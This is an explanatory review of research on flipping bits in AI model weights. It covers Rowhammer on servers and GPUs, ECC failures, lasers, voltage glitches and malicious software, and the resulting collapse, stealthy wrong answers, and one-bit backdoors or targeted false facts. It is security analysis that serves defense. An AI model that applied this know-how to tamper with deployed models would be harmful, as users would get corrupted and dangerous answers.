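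Even the most promising flips often failed. The attack shortlists 100 flips per model and tries them all. In the BF16 models, between 8 and 53 of the 100 pushed MMLU accuracy below chance. In six of the seven 8-bit integer models, two flips did so, and in the seventh, none did. So "one flip suffices" means that the researchers could find such a flip, not that most flips do harm, even among those shortlisted.

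Guo and colleagues reported the best of three runs and scored each flip on only 100 questions. That is too few to measure a small drop in accuracy, but a fall from 70% to zero cannot be due to chance.

Guessing on four-option questions would score 25%, but a model that writes gibberish scores zero because Guo and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the model's output exactly matches the reference answer. They also tried the flips they had chosen for MMLU on other tests. Two models fell to zero on school math problems, where they had to write out an answer. But on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, Llama-3.1-8B still scored 32% and Qwen3-8B scored 41%. The software used for that test normally compares the probabilities that a model gives to the listed options, so even a broken model always picks one. Much the same damage can therefore lower a score to 0% under one scoring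 method and to 25% under the other.

### Attacks without test data

Galil and colleagues tested how much damage an attacker could do without any test questions. Their most striking result came from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. Flipping the signs of two weights reduced its score on math problems from 78% to 0%. The damaged model kept repeating a sentence offering to help with the solution.

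The two weights belonged to different experts, each of which handles only some tokens. Galil and colleagues suggest that a damaged expert can still affect tokens that never use it, because once it has processed part of the question, attention carries the error to later tokens. In one case they examined, a single exponent flip wrecked the model even though the damaged expert handled only about 4% of the tokens.

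The other two models they tested held out longer. The table gives the number of sign flips and the score that remained.

| Model | Undamaged score | Flips chosen without running the model | Flips chosen after one run on random input | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 78% | 2 flips: 0% | 4 flips: 0% | 27 flips: 70% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 14 flips: 0% | 4 flips: 4% | 100 flips: 80% |
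| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 32 flips: 0% | 17 flips: 0% | 100 flips: 92% |

The test had only 50 questions, so a model that got none right could still have a true score of up to about 6%, but that is far below the 78% it started with.

A bigger problem is that the columns of chosen flips show results for the best setting for each model. The researchers chose weights either from the whole network or only from its early part, and neither setting was best for all three models. With the worse setting, the largest model needed seven flips instead of two. Qwen3-4B lost only 2.3% of its accuracy after 30 flips chosen without running the model. An attacker who could not run the model would have to guess which setting to use, and would achieve the two-flip result only by guessing correctly.

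Exponent flips were much more destructive. One chosen flip of the highest exponent bit in each of the three models reduced it to 0%, and one random flip of this kind reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking to 6%. Galil and colleagues did not test quantized language models, which may respond differently.

### An attack without the weights

Galil and colleagues still assume that the attacker can read the weights, but CoarseHammer, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, requires knowing only the network's structure. It exploits the few short tensors (arrays of numbers) that quantization leaves in a more precise format, such as the biases of image classifiers and the normalization multipliers of language models.

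In ResNet18, one random flip in a high-precision tensor reduced accuracy from 95.9% by a median of 75 percentage points, while one in a quantized tensor had a median effect of zero. A typical flip in a high-precision tensor also changed 54% of the network's activations by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for a typical flip in a quantized tensor.

Quantized models look robust in random tests because a random flip almost always lands in a quantized tensor. These tensors hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of the stored bits in the six small image and speech classifiers that Abumandour and colleagues tested, and over 99.96% in the four language models. For most models, median accuracy barely changed after up to 64 flips spread over all the bits.

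Flips inside quantized tensors can also cause collapse, though. In one of the language models, 64 random flips led to collapse in 12.5% of runs. Fewer than one bit in 2,500 lies outside the quantized tensors, so 64 random flips would hit a high-precision tensor in at most about 2.5% of runs. Most of the collapses must have come from flips inside the quantized tensors.

CoarseHammer chooses its flips at random within the high-precision tensors. In simulations with 1,000 runs per model, it reduced each of the ten models to random-guess accuracy in 81.5% to 100% of runs, with a limit of 32 flips for the classifiers and 64 for the language models. The median number of flips was at most 14 for any classifier and 24 for any language model. These medians exclude failed runs, so counting every attempt would give somewhat higher numbers.

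Language models needed more flips than the classifiers because they store their high-precision numbers in floating point, where flipping a fraction bit changes the number only slightly. The classifiers store theirs as 32-bit integers, where flipping one of the upper bits changes the number by a huge amount, whatever its value was.

The attack does not use the weights' values, so further training does not make the attacker's information outdated. Abumandour and colleagues trained the six classifiers for 50 more rounds, flipping up to four bits per round. Four of the classifiers fell to random-guess accuracy in every run. The other two recovered somewhat between flips, but by the end ResNet18's accuracy had still fallen from about 95% to an average of 16.4%, and ResNet50's from about 96% to an average of 24.6%.

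#### The test on a real machine

Abumandour and colleagues also ran the attack on a physical server with 16 gigabytes of ordinary memory, using Rowhammer from a program without special privileges. The attack bypassed the memory's standard built-in protection against Rowhammer. In nine of the ten models, median accuracy ended no more than 0.3 percentage points above guessing. The tenth, ResNet50, ended at 13.4%, compared with 11.2% for guessing. Fewer than 3% of the attacks on classifiers crashed the program running the model, and none of those on language models did.

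The attack on a real machine is much stronger evidence than a simulation, but it does not confirm that a small number of flips is enough for language models. Each time a language model loaded, an average of 125 to 130 flips landed in the targeted tensors, compared with an average of between 2 and 14 for the classifiers. The accuracy figures come from a single server whose memory was quite prone to errors. About 37 bits per million could flip in the part the researchers surveyed, whereas they had simulated the attack on memory with as few as 0.01 such bits per million. The largest model tested had 3.8 billion weights.

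#### Two defenses that failed

Two published defenses did little to stop CoarseHammer. The first, Ranger, limits each layer's output to the largest value seen on normal inputs. It did not change the attack's success rate on any of the six classifiers. Abumandour and colleagues explain that a network running on 8-bit integers already limits its outputs to nearly the same range. A flipped bias pushes its output to the edge of that range on every input, and Ranger's limit leaves it there. Stricter limits reduced the success rate on ResNet50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the attack still worked in at least 96.8% of runs on the other five.

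The second defense, Aegis, adds extra exits, which are points inside the network where it can output an answer, and picks among them at random for each input. A flip in one layer should then affect only later exits. Against the method of Rakin and colleagues, Aegis raised the number of flips needed by up to 38 times. CoarseHammer still reduced ResNet18 to chance accuracy in every run, though the median number of flips rose from four to six. Most of the tensors it targets in this network come early and so affect nearly all the exits. Training the extra exits on CoarseHammer's flips raised the median to ten, but the attack still succeeded in 99% of runs.

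### What simulated flips leave out

Apart from the server test, the collapse experiments whose methods are described here were simulations. On real hardware, an attacker can change a chosen bit only if its memory cell can be flipped in the needed direction.

Abumandour and colleagues calculated how much this matters for Rowhammer. Suppose one memory cell in 100 million can flip, and the attacker can choose from a gigabyte of memory, divided into 262,144 pages. A chosen bit has a fixed position within its page, so each page offers one chance of a suitable cell. The chance of finding at least one is about 262,144 divided by 100 million, or 0.26%. If the attack needs 28 chosen bits, each on a different page, the chance is about 2 × 10^−113. By contrast, the probability that at least one bit could be flipped somewhere in CoarseHammer's target tensors was 94.8% or more.

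The same calculation gives a very different result for poor memory. At the test server's rate of 37 flippable cells per million, there would be about ten suitable cells for any one chosen bit, or about five if half of them flip the wrong way. A simulated attack that needs one flip might well work on a real machine with bad memory, but one that needs dozens of exact flips would be far harder to reproduce. The calculation assumes that weak cells are scattered independently, and it covers only the search for a suitable cell.

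Memory chips also differ widely in how many of their bits can be flipped. Hong and colleagues first built their Rowhammer attack on a physical machine, but switched to simulations based on a database of 12 memory setups because they decided that results from their own chips would be hard to generalize. Flips from 0 to 1 do the damage in floating-point weights, and the number recorded ranged from 1,365 in the least vulnerable setup to 21,538 in the most vulnerable. In these simulations, even an attacker who knew nothing about the model could sometimes destroy up to 99% of its accuracy with one flip.

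Large models usually run on graphics processors, which have their own memory. The server test did not cover these processors, but researchers have flipped bits in their memory too, in an attack called GPUHammer.

The choice of models also limits the results. The language models in these collapse experiments are all openly released, and the largest has 30 billion weights. Size alone offers no obvious protection. Galil and colleagues saw no clear link between size and fragility in five families of image classifiers, and Guo and colleagues found more harmful candidates in the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen3 than in the 4-billion-weight one. But nobody in these studies attacked a leading commercial model. The weights of such models are secret, and each model may run on many machines, in which case a flip in one machine's memory would damage only the copy stored there.

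## Can a few changes make a model worse without breaking it?

Yes, but researchers have demonstrated this much less thoroughly than collapse. Several papers call their attacks stealthy, but they use the word for quite different results. Guo and colleagues call a flip stealthy if the changed weight stays within the normal range of its layer, even if the model then scores 0%. Some other attacks keep the model's text readable while destroying most of its accuracy, and others change its behavior only in chosen cases. A modest loss of quality across many tasks has mostly appeared as a side effect of attacks with other aims.

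### Wrong answers in readable text

*SilentStriker* tried to make five open models, with 3 to 32 billion weights each, give wrong but fluent answers. It simulated 50 bit flips in the 8-bit version of each model and 100 in the 4-bit version.

The paper's main example is the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school math word problems, fell from 65.7% to 7.6%. The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o, rate how natural the replies sounded from 0 to 100. The average rating fell only from 66.0 to 61.1. The paper's detailed results, which the table below uses, give 63.0 instead of 61.1.

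| Model (8-bit) | GSM8K accuracy | Naturalness of GSM8K replies | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% → 7.6% | 66.0 → 63.0 | 19.5 → 60.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.3% → 12.3% | 78.1 → 60.5 | 24.7 → 74.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% → 8.7% | 83.4 → 66.8 | 23.9 → 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 83.2% → 0.0% | 91.2 → 60.8 | 28.1 → 114.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.7% → 9.1% | 83.8 → 61.2 | 11.0 → 65.7 |

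In the main example, Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the naturalness rating of the replies fell by 3 points. This was the smallest fall in the 15 comparisons, which covered five 8-bit models on three tests each. The average fall was about 20 points.

Text could also score in the low 60s without making sense. GPT-4o was instructed to be as generous as possible and to ignore whether the text was true, logical or coherent. Scores of 60 to 80 were for text that might contain clear grammatical errors or even be meaningless, as long as a reader could still recognize some words or phrases.

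The paper's sample replies show how much this range can include. Asked for the tallest mountain in the world, the damaged Llama-3.1-8B named Mauna Kea in a normal sentence, which could easily mislead someone who didn't know the answer. Asked for the boiling point of water, it produced a reply that read as if written by someone hoping for a simple answer, "something like 0.7C or 1.2C". A request to explain relativity produced a vague remark about some paragraphs being complicated. These last two replies are made of English words, but most users would realize that something was wrong.

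### Fluent text and undetected damage

*SilentStriker* argues that the wrong answers its attack causes are much harder to detect because they resemble hallucinations, the confident errors that undamaged language models also make. That is reasonable for a single reply like the one about Mauna Kea, but much less convincing for a model that gets 92% of its math problems wrong.

Even a tiny accuracy test would usually expose the damage. The owner of Llama-3.1-8B could ask it ten GSM8K questions and investigate if it got two or fewer right. At the accuracies above, the damaged model would fail this check about 96% of the time, and the healthy one about 0.4%. Measuring perplexity would also reveal the damage, since perplexity rose to two to six times its normal value in the five models.

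The attack therefore hides the damage only from people who read the replies without checking them. That could still matter, because people often ask a chatbot questions they can't answer themselves, and an owner may not test a model again after installing it. The experiment measured how readable the text was, but it included no users or owners, so it didn't test whether they would notice the damage.

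The models lost nearly all of their ability on these tests, with accuracy after the attack between 0% and 12.6% in all 15 comparisons. In the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy dropped sharply within the first 20 flips and then changed little up to 60.

### Single flips with milder effects

Experiments on collapse usually report the worst flips that a search can find and omit any milder ones. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*. They used each of five search methods from earlier attacks to shortlist 64 bits in three language models, then simulated flipping each bit on its own. They stored the attacked weights as 8-bit integers. After each flip, the model answered 1,140 four-option questions from MMLU and predicted text from Wikipedia.

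A model that loses only part of its accuracy may still be broken. A search method from Das and colleagues chose 64 bits to flip in Llama-2-7B, and 63 of the flips each caused the model to lose between a tenth and a half of its accuracy. A model with that loss might still be usable, but 61 of the 64 flips also raised perplexity from 8.4 to at least 1,000, which means the model could hardly predict ordinary text.

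The scoring explains most of this contradiction. Undamaged Llama-2-7B answered only 47.1% of the questions correctly. Guessing would score about 25%, so falling to that level would be a relative drop of 1 − 25/47.1, or 0.47. A model that had lost all its knowledge would therefore still be counted among those with a drop between 0.1 and 0.5.

The model's outputs also point to collapse. For 60 of the 64 flips, the most likely token was something other than A, B, C or D on at least 90% of the questions, often a line break or a blank space. If the score had depended on that token, accuracy could not have exceeded 10% for these flips, so the score must have come from comparing the probabilities of the four letters. Even a broken model scores near 25% by that method.

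Mistral-7B started at 64.1% accuracy, so falling to the level of guessing would be a relative drop of 0.61. The same search method chose 64 bits in this model, and 62 of them caused a relative drop of at least 0.5. The damage was probably similar in the two models, and looks milder in Llama-2-7B only because that model had less accuracy to lose.

Wang and colleagues also tested models that answer questions about pictures and are built on one of these language models. They flipped the same 64 bits in three such models based on Llama-2-7B, and every flip caused a relative drop of at least 0.5. The questions were open-ended, so guessing would score close to zero. This result fits the explanation that multiple-choice scoring had hidden a collapse, although the comparison is imperfect because the weights differ somewhat from those of the original language model.

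Adding up the results for all five search methods gives 320 flips per language model:

| Model | Undamaged accuracy | Relative drop if guessing | Flips with a drop below 0.1 | Flips with a drop from 0.1 to 0.5 | Flips with a drop of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.1% | 0.47 | 235 | 83 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 0.61 | 197 | 3 | 120 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.4% | 0.54 | 315 | 2 | 3 |

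In Mistral-7B, only three flips did moderate damage, and the rest did either very little or a great deal. Llama-2-7B offers slightly better evidence that moderate damage is possible. If we leave out the search method that caused the apparent contradiction, the counts imply at least eight cases in which a flip caused a relative drop between 0.1 and 0.5 while perplexity stayed below 100. Those models may still have produced usable text, though a perplexity near 100 would be far worse than the normal 8.4. The group of flips that did very little damage could also include some small but real losses, because it covers any drop of up to 0.1 as well as no drop at all.

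Gemma-2-2B was mostly unharmed. Only one of the five search methods, that of Rakin and colleagues, found any damaging flips, and it found five. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model is more resistant partly because it has fewer extremely large activations, but they did not test this. The result also depends on the search methods, and a different one might find more harmful bits.

Some flips changed the answers without changing the score much. Using the method of Rakin and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, the researchers found 18 flips that each made the model give the same output on more than half of the questions. For 16 of the 18, that output was "A". Yet for at least 14 of them, the relative drop in accuracy was below 0.1. This is possible if the model mostly switches to "A" on questions it would have got wrong anyway.

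An owner who watched only the accuracy score could miss such a change, though counting how often the model gives each answer might reveal it. But the paper does not report how often the undamaged model answers A. If it already answered A on nearly half of the questions, the flips may have changed little.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, claim that flipping a single bit can make a language model state false facts or reason less well. Average accuracy ranged from 18% to 38% depending on which part of the model the flips hit, compared with 57% after random flips. But the paper describes its tests in units of 500 bit flips, so it is hard to tell how much damage a single flip did.

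### Damage to one behavior

An ordinary accuracy test cannot reveal a change that affects only inputs the test doesn't include, such as pictures with a backdoor's trigger, which may be a small patch in one corner.

*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that flipping one bit was enough to put a backdoor in image classifiers with full-precision weights. The attack, OneFlip, made the classifiers give the attacker's chosen label to an average of 99.6% of images with the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by an average of 0.06%, or about six images in 10,000. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, Luo and Zeng, 2025) reports similar results for quantized classifiers. Its attack, SOLEFLIP, succeeded on 98.9% of images with the trigger and had no measurable effect on average accuracy.

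A backdoor made with exactly one flip would be almost invisible to anyone who checked only accuracy. But Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ROBBIN* that OneFlip did much worse on real memory, because Rowhammer also flipped bits the attacker had not chosen. They tested two classifiers on three memory modules from different manufacturers. The smaller classifier held up well on the module with the fewest weak cells. In the other five combinations, accuracy on ordinary images fell from above 90% to between 52% and 78%, and the trigger worked on only 67–86% of images. An owner would have a good chance of noticing losses that large. Roy and colleagues were comparing OneFlip with a rival attack of their own, so an independent repeat would be useful.

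ROBBIN allows for the unwanted flips and does not try to use only one flip. It caused between 70 and 434 flips in the 8-bit classifiers, and the trigger then worked on about 90% of images or more. That figure overstates the effect of the damaged weights, because the trigger patch covered about a tenth of the picture and already produced the attacker's label on undamaged versions of the smaller classifier, for 49% or 62% of images depending on the number format.

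All of these backdoors were laboratory demonstrations. Johnivan reported in August 2025 that OneFlip had not yet appeared in real-world attacks (*AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable*).

*TFL* tests targeted errors on two questions, one about the first US president and one about the world's highest mountain. Between 3 and 14 flips made each of three models give wrong but plausible answers to both, such as John Adams and Mount Chimborazo. *TFL* describes the effect on unrelated questions as absent or minor.

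That is difficult to judge because the paper's main results do not include scores for the undamaged models. *SilentStriker* reports that undamaged 8-bit versions of the same three models scored 71–75% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The versions with targeted errors scored 36–52% in the first paper. The two papers must have tested the models somewhat differently, since two of the damaged models scored higher on reading comprehension than the undamaged ones did in *SilentStriker*. Even so, gaps of 23 to 39 points on TriviaQA suggest that the flips may have harmed the models' knowledge well beyond the two chosen questions.

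The damage also spread further when the chosen answers were less plausible. The researchers needed 32 flips instead of 4 to make Qwen3-8B give a Japanese first name as the president and an invented mountain as the highest. The model then scored 60% on math problems, compared with 81% after the flips for the plausible answers.

Flips can also make replies needlessly long, which uses more of the provider's computing time and can cost users money. *BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models with 1.5 to 16 billion weights on 100 prompts. After one to four flips, at least 90% of each model's replies reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. One flip increased Llama-3-8B's average reply from 260 tokens to 2,048. When asked for the capital of France, it correctly named Paris, described the city, and then repeated its praise until it reached the limit.

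The researchers wanted the models to remain accurate, but they measured only grammar and readability. The text had at most two grammatical errors per 100 words, but it became noticeably harder to read in two of the three models they checked. An accuracy test that checks only for the right answer might well miss this kind of damage. The damage would show up in a record of reply lengths, since the average reply of Llama-3-8B became almost eight times as long.

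### Small losses across many tasks

The clearest examples of a small general loss come from attacks designed to preserve accuracy. In Roy and colleagues' tests on real memory, the backdoor reduced the ordinary accuracy of one 8-bit classifier from 90.7% to an average of 85.4%, and that of the other from 93.6% to 91.4%. These are relative drops of about 6% and 2%. The damage lasted until the model was reloaded from an intact file.

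Researchers have also weakened the safety behavior of language models by flipping a small number of bits. When *SilentStriker* tested one such attack for comparison on five 8-bit models, their scores on ordinary tests fell by only about 2 to 8 percentage points. Perplexity showed the damage more clearly, rising by at least half in every model and from 11.0 to 29.4 in QwQ-32B.

These results show that a damaged model can keep most of its ability, which fits the small average losses that Huang and colleagues measured after random flips. Hong and colleagues' view that an informed attacker can tune the damage is plausible, but none of the attacks described in this section aimed for a modest general loss, so their results don't show how reliably an attacker could cause one.

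The loss may also not stay modest on tasks that the attacker had not checked. The TriviaQA scores in *TFL* suggest that a model can lose much of its factual knowledge and still do well on math and reading. The best evidence that small losses can last on real hardware comes from two image classifiers on one desktop computer, while the evidence for language models comes mostly from simulations and short tests.

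The evidence for collapse is much stronger, since several research groups have caused it in many models and one has done so on a real server. Narrow damage is well established in simulated attacks on image classifiers, but the retest of OneFlip suggests that the damage is much harder to keep narrow on physical memory. Small, general and lasting degradation is a realistic possibility, since researchers have seen it as a by-product, but they have not yet shown that an attacker can reliably produce it in a large language model.

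## How could someone change the weights of a running model?

Most of the experiments described so far flipped bits in a test copy of a model. To damage a model that people are using, an attacker has to change the copy in the computer's memory or the file from which the computer loads it. Rowhammer can change the copy in memory without special privileges. Researchers have used it to wreck image classifiers on a graphics card and, in CoarseHammer, models on an ordinary server. Lasers can disturb small devices at close range. Someone who controls the computer can write new weights directly, so they have little obvious reason to change only a handful of bits.

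### Rowhammer on graphics cards

Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every cell, typically at least once every 64 milliseconds. The cells sit in rows, and the computer must activate a whole row to read any part of it. Each activation slightly disturbs the neighboring rows. If a program activates one row thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell in a neighboring row may lose enough charge for its bit to flip. The program never writes to the damaged row, so the rules that stop one program from writing to another's memory don't prevent the flip.

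Newer memory has generally been easier to disturb. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of activations needed fell from 139,000 in DDR3, an older type of memory, to 10,000 in its successor and 4,800 in a low-power version. Manufacturers responded with a defense that looks for rows that are activated unusually often and refreshes their neighbors early. But it can track only a limited number of rows at once, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to overwhelm it.

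Rowhammer is harder on graphics processors (GPUs) because their memory responds up to four times more slowly, refreshes more often and has an undocumented layout. Lin and colleagues were the first to overcome these obstacles. They flipped eight bits across four memory banks of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory.

Lin and colleagues ran five well-known image classifiers with FP16 weights and flipped the highest exponent bit of a single weight in each. Accuracy fell below 1% in all five, and in the most extreme case it dropped from 80% to 0.1%.

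The four banks hold about half a gigabyte, so only about one bit in 540 million could flip. The attack still worked because it hardly matters which weight sits on the weak cell. Flipping the highest exponent bit did serious damage in about 42% of the weights that Hong and colleagues sampled in VGG16. The cell only has to line up with that bit, which is one of 16 in each weight. If the eight cells were in random positions, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one lined up with it. A search of the whole card would probably find dozens that do.

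The attacker also needs access to the card that runs the model. Lin and colleagues assume a cloud service that lets several customers take turns on one card, so the attacker's program and the victim's model have data in the same memory. The attacker needs only ordinary user rights, but ECC must be off. Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers turn it off. A company that rents whole servers for its model and runs only trusted programs on them would not be exposed to this attack.

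Three attacks in early April 2026 targeted the computer rather than the model. A graphics card's page tables record which parts of its memory each program may use, and flipping bits in these tables can give a program access to memory that isn't its own. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, describes how two teams independently used this to take over the whole computer, in attacks called GDDRHammer and GeForge. GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on the RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on the A6000.

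Both attacks worked only with the IOMMU off. This component limits how much of the computer's main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach, and Schneier notes that it is off by default in the machine's basic settings. The third attack, GPUBreach, followed a day later and worked even with the IOMMU on.

None of these three attacks has to alter a weight. But an attacker who has taken over the machine can set any number of weights to any value, so the small number of weak cells no longer limits the damage.

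### How ECC works, and how it fails

Suppose a memory stores seven bits, numbered 1 to 7, some for data and the rest for checking. It sets the check bits so that each of three overlapping groups contains an even number of 1s. Group 1 is positions 1, 3, 5 and 7; group 2 is positions 2, 3, 6 and 7; and group 4 is positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. If one bit flips, the numbers of the groups that now contain an odd number of 1s add up to its position. For example, if bit 6 flips, groups 2 and 4 have odd counts, and 2 + 4 = 6, so the memory flips bit 6 back.

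Two flips defeat this scheme. If bits 3 and 5 flip, the first group still comes out even because it contains both, but the other two come out odd, which again points to bit 6. An eighth bit, set to make the total number of 1s even, lets the memory detect two flips. They leave the total even but some groups odd, which one flip can't do. The memory then reports an error that it can't repair.

Three flips can look like one. If bits 1, 3 and 5 flip, all three groups and the total come out odd, just as they would if only bit 7 had flipped. The memory then "corrects" bit 7, which was right, leaving four wrong bits and raising no alarm, which is called silent data corruption.

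Real memory protects larger units in a similar way. NVIDIA's workstation cards use two bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data, which takes up 6.25% of the memory. According to Lin and colleagues, turning ECC on can slow a running model on the A6000 by up to 10%. All the flips they had found in 2025 were single-bit flips, which ECC can repair. NVIDIA therefore recommended ECC, noting in a July 2025 security notice that the researchers had shown it to work, as quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

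It worked because flips were so rare. The same group then made them far more common. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain that earlier attacks on graphics cards spent much of their effort on decoy rows, which divert the memory's built-in defense. GPUThor concentrates on the rows next to the target, which raised the number of flips per gigabyte on the A6000 from 16 to 114,488. Across four banks on each of four cards, the researchers found 387 cases of two flips in the same 16-byte unit and two cases of three flips.

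Those counts are close to what chance would produce. Let p be the share of bits that can flip, and suppose that weak cells are scattered independently. A 16-byte unit has 128 bits, so the probability that it contains two weak ones is about

(128 × 127 / 2) × p² = 8,128 p².

On the most vulnerable card, the A5000, p was about 44 in a million. Its four banks contained about 16.8 million units, so we expect about 263 pairs, and the researchers found 306. At the rate seen in 2025, the same formula gives about a 1 in 11,000 chance of even one pair in the A6000's 48 gigabytes. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the flip rate, ECC went from a very good defense to a weak one in about a year.

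The researchers could test with ECC turned on only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three cards did not offer the option. The Hacker News reports that a day of hammering one bank caused 11 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one silent error. The paper gives a higher average of one unrepairable error an hour. Each unrepairable error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card, which can take up to 20 minutes in the cloud.

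Lin and colleagues also took over a machine that had ECC turned on. This was possible partly because the card keeps running for about ten milliseconds after it detects an error it cannot repair, and programs can use the corrupted data during that time.

Changing a chosen weight without ECC detecting it would be much harder. It takes at least three flips in one 16-byte unit, and the day-long test produced one silent error. The attack would also leave evidence, because the card counts the errors it repairs. On the A5000 there were about 300 flips for every pair. The researchers advise owners to monitor that count, avoid sharing cards between customers and restrict untrusted programs. But an attacker who takes over the machine can change the weights without flipping any more bits.

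### Which cards are vulnerable?

Researchers have produced flips on five NVIDIA cards, all with GDDR6 memory and all from the Ampere generation, which dates from 2020–2021.

| Card | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | 16 flips per gigabyte with GPUHammer, 758 with GDDRHammer, 114,488 with GPUThor |
| RTX A5000 | GDDR6 | 377,552 flips per gigabyte with GPUThor |
| RTX A4500 | GDDR6 | 75,024 flips per gigabyte with GPUThor |
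| RTX A4000 | GDDR6 | 72,768 flips per gigabyte with GPUThor |
| RTX 3060 | GDDR6 | 1,171 flips in total with GeForge |
| RTX 3080 | GDDR6 | no flips with GPUHammer |
| A100 | HBM | no flips with GPUHammer |

The last two results are weak evidence of safety. GPUHammer found only eight flips even on the card where it worked, and GPUThor later produced thousands of times as many per gigabyte on the same model of card. The 3080 may have needed a stronger attack. Lin and colleagues say differences in memory supplier or temperature could also explain the results. They tested few cards because the memory is soldered on, so testing different memory means buying or renting another card.

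The A100 matters most for large language models, which generally run on server cards with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nobody in these studies flipped a bit in HBM on a graphics card, though earlier tests with special equipment produced flips in an older version, HBM2, after about 20,000 activations. In 2025, Lin and colleagues considered two newer cards, the H100 and the RTX 5090, unaffected. The memory chips in both have their own internal ECC, which probably hides single flips. The researchers warned that future attacks might get past this ECC by causing several flips at once, as GPUThor later did with the ECC on the A6000.

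Results from ordinary servers and graphics cards are now surprisingly similar. About 37 bits per million could flip in the server on which CoarseHammer ran, compared with 44 per million on the A5000, a workstation graphics card. So a shared workstation card is about as exposed as a server with poor memory. There is too little evidence to say much about the cards that run the largest models.

### Lasers, glitches and tampering by hand

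An attacker with physical access to the device can disturb the chip directly, for example with a laser. A laser pulse frees electric charge inside a transistor and can switch it on for a moment. If the pulse hits a memory cell, the stored bit may flip and stay flipped until something overwrites it. If it hits while the chip is reading a weight or carrying out an instruction, that one calculation goes wrong but the stored weight doesn't change.

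The 2018 laser attack by Breier and colleagues was of the second kind. Even against a cheap microcontroller, the light had to hit the bare silicon at the right spot and the right moment in the calculation. A modern graphics processor is a much harder target because it performs thousands of calculations at once and its memory sits in separate chips.

A voltage glitch takes less equipment. The attacker briefly lowers the chip's supply voltage, so some signals arrive too late and the chip computes a wrong value or skips an instruction. The attacker needs electrical contact with the power supply and good timing. The whole chip usually shares that supply, so the attacker can choose when the fault happens but has little control over where. A glitch is therefore a poor way to change one particular weight, and its effects usually end with the calculation it disturbed.

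Both methods also damage only one device at a time. They make most sense when the person who can reach a device is not the one who relies on it, as with a security camera on a public wall. Even then, an attacker could disable the camera by covering its lens, so changing the weights would be worthwhile only if the attacker needed the owner to keep trusting the device.

Physical tampering can threaten servers too. Confidential computing encrypts a customer's data in memory to protect it even from the cloud's operator and other customers. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small, cheap device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and blocks some writes. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor cannot detect that it is out of date.

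De Meulemeester and colleagues interfered with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD systems. On the Intel systems, they could also forge the evidence a customer would use to check whether a virtual machine was trustworthy. They did not try to damage an AI model, but encrypting memory is not enough on its own to guarantee that a model's weights stay intact. The attacker needs a few minutes of physical access to the server, so locked doors and trustworthy staff remain an important part of the defense.

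### Software that can write to memory

Weights are ordinary data in memory, and any program with sufficient rights can overwrite them. Error-correcting (ECC) memory doesn't protect against this, because it calculates new check bits for whatever the program writes.

In a laboratory test reported in *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) used a malicious module to change a model's weights in a graphics card's memory, which corrupted the model's answers. The module was written in Python, a language used for much AI software. An attacker would first have to get such a module into the software that runs the model, perhaps by hiding it in a package that developers download. Stojaczyk and Tinoco argue that ordinary security tools miss the change because those tools monitor the main processor. Both researchers work for Stealthium, which sells a tool to detect such changes.

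The test used a published editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes weights very differently from a bit flip. ROME takes two lists of numbers, u and v, and adds uᵢ × vⱼ to the weight in row i and column j of a matrix. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this normally changes nearly all of the 16.8 million weights, most of them by a small amount. An attacker who can write to memory doesn't have to limit the number of changes, and altering many weights slightly gives more control over the model's output than altering a few drastically.

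The most publicized demonstration came from Eclypsium, which sells security for hardware and firmware, the built-in software that runs a machine's components. It published the report *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure* in October 2026. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) reports that the researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a considerably higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes another example, in which an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would not notice it.

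The attacker must first get into either a data processing unit (DPU) or a baseboard management controller (BMC). A DPU is a card that handles a server's network traffic and storage, and in the demonstration it could read and change the machine's memory. A BMC is a small separate computer that administrators use to control a server remotely. According to Kalaycı, certain protective settings must also be turned off.

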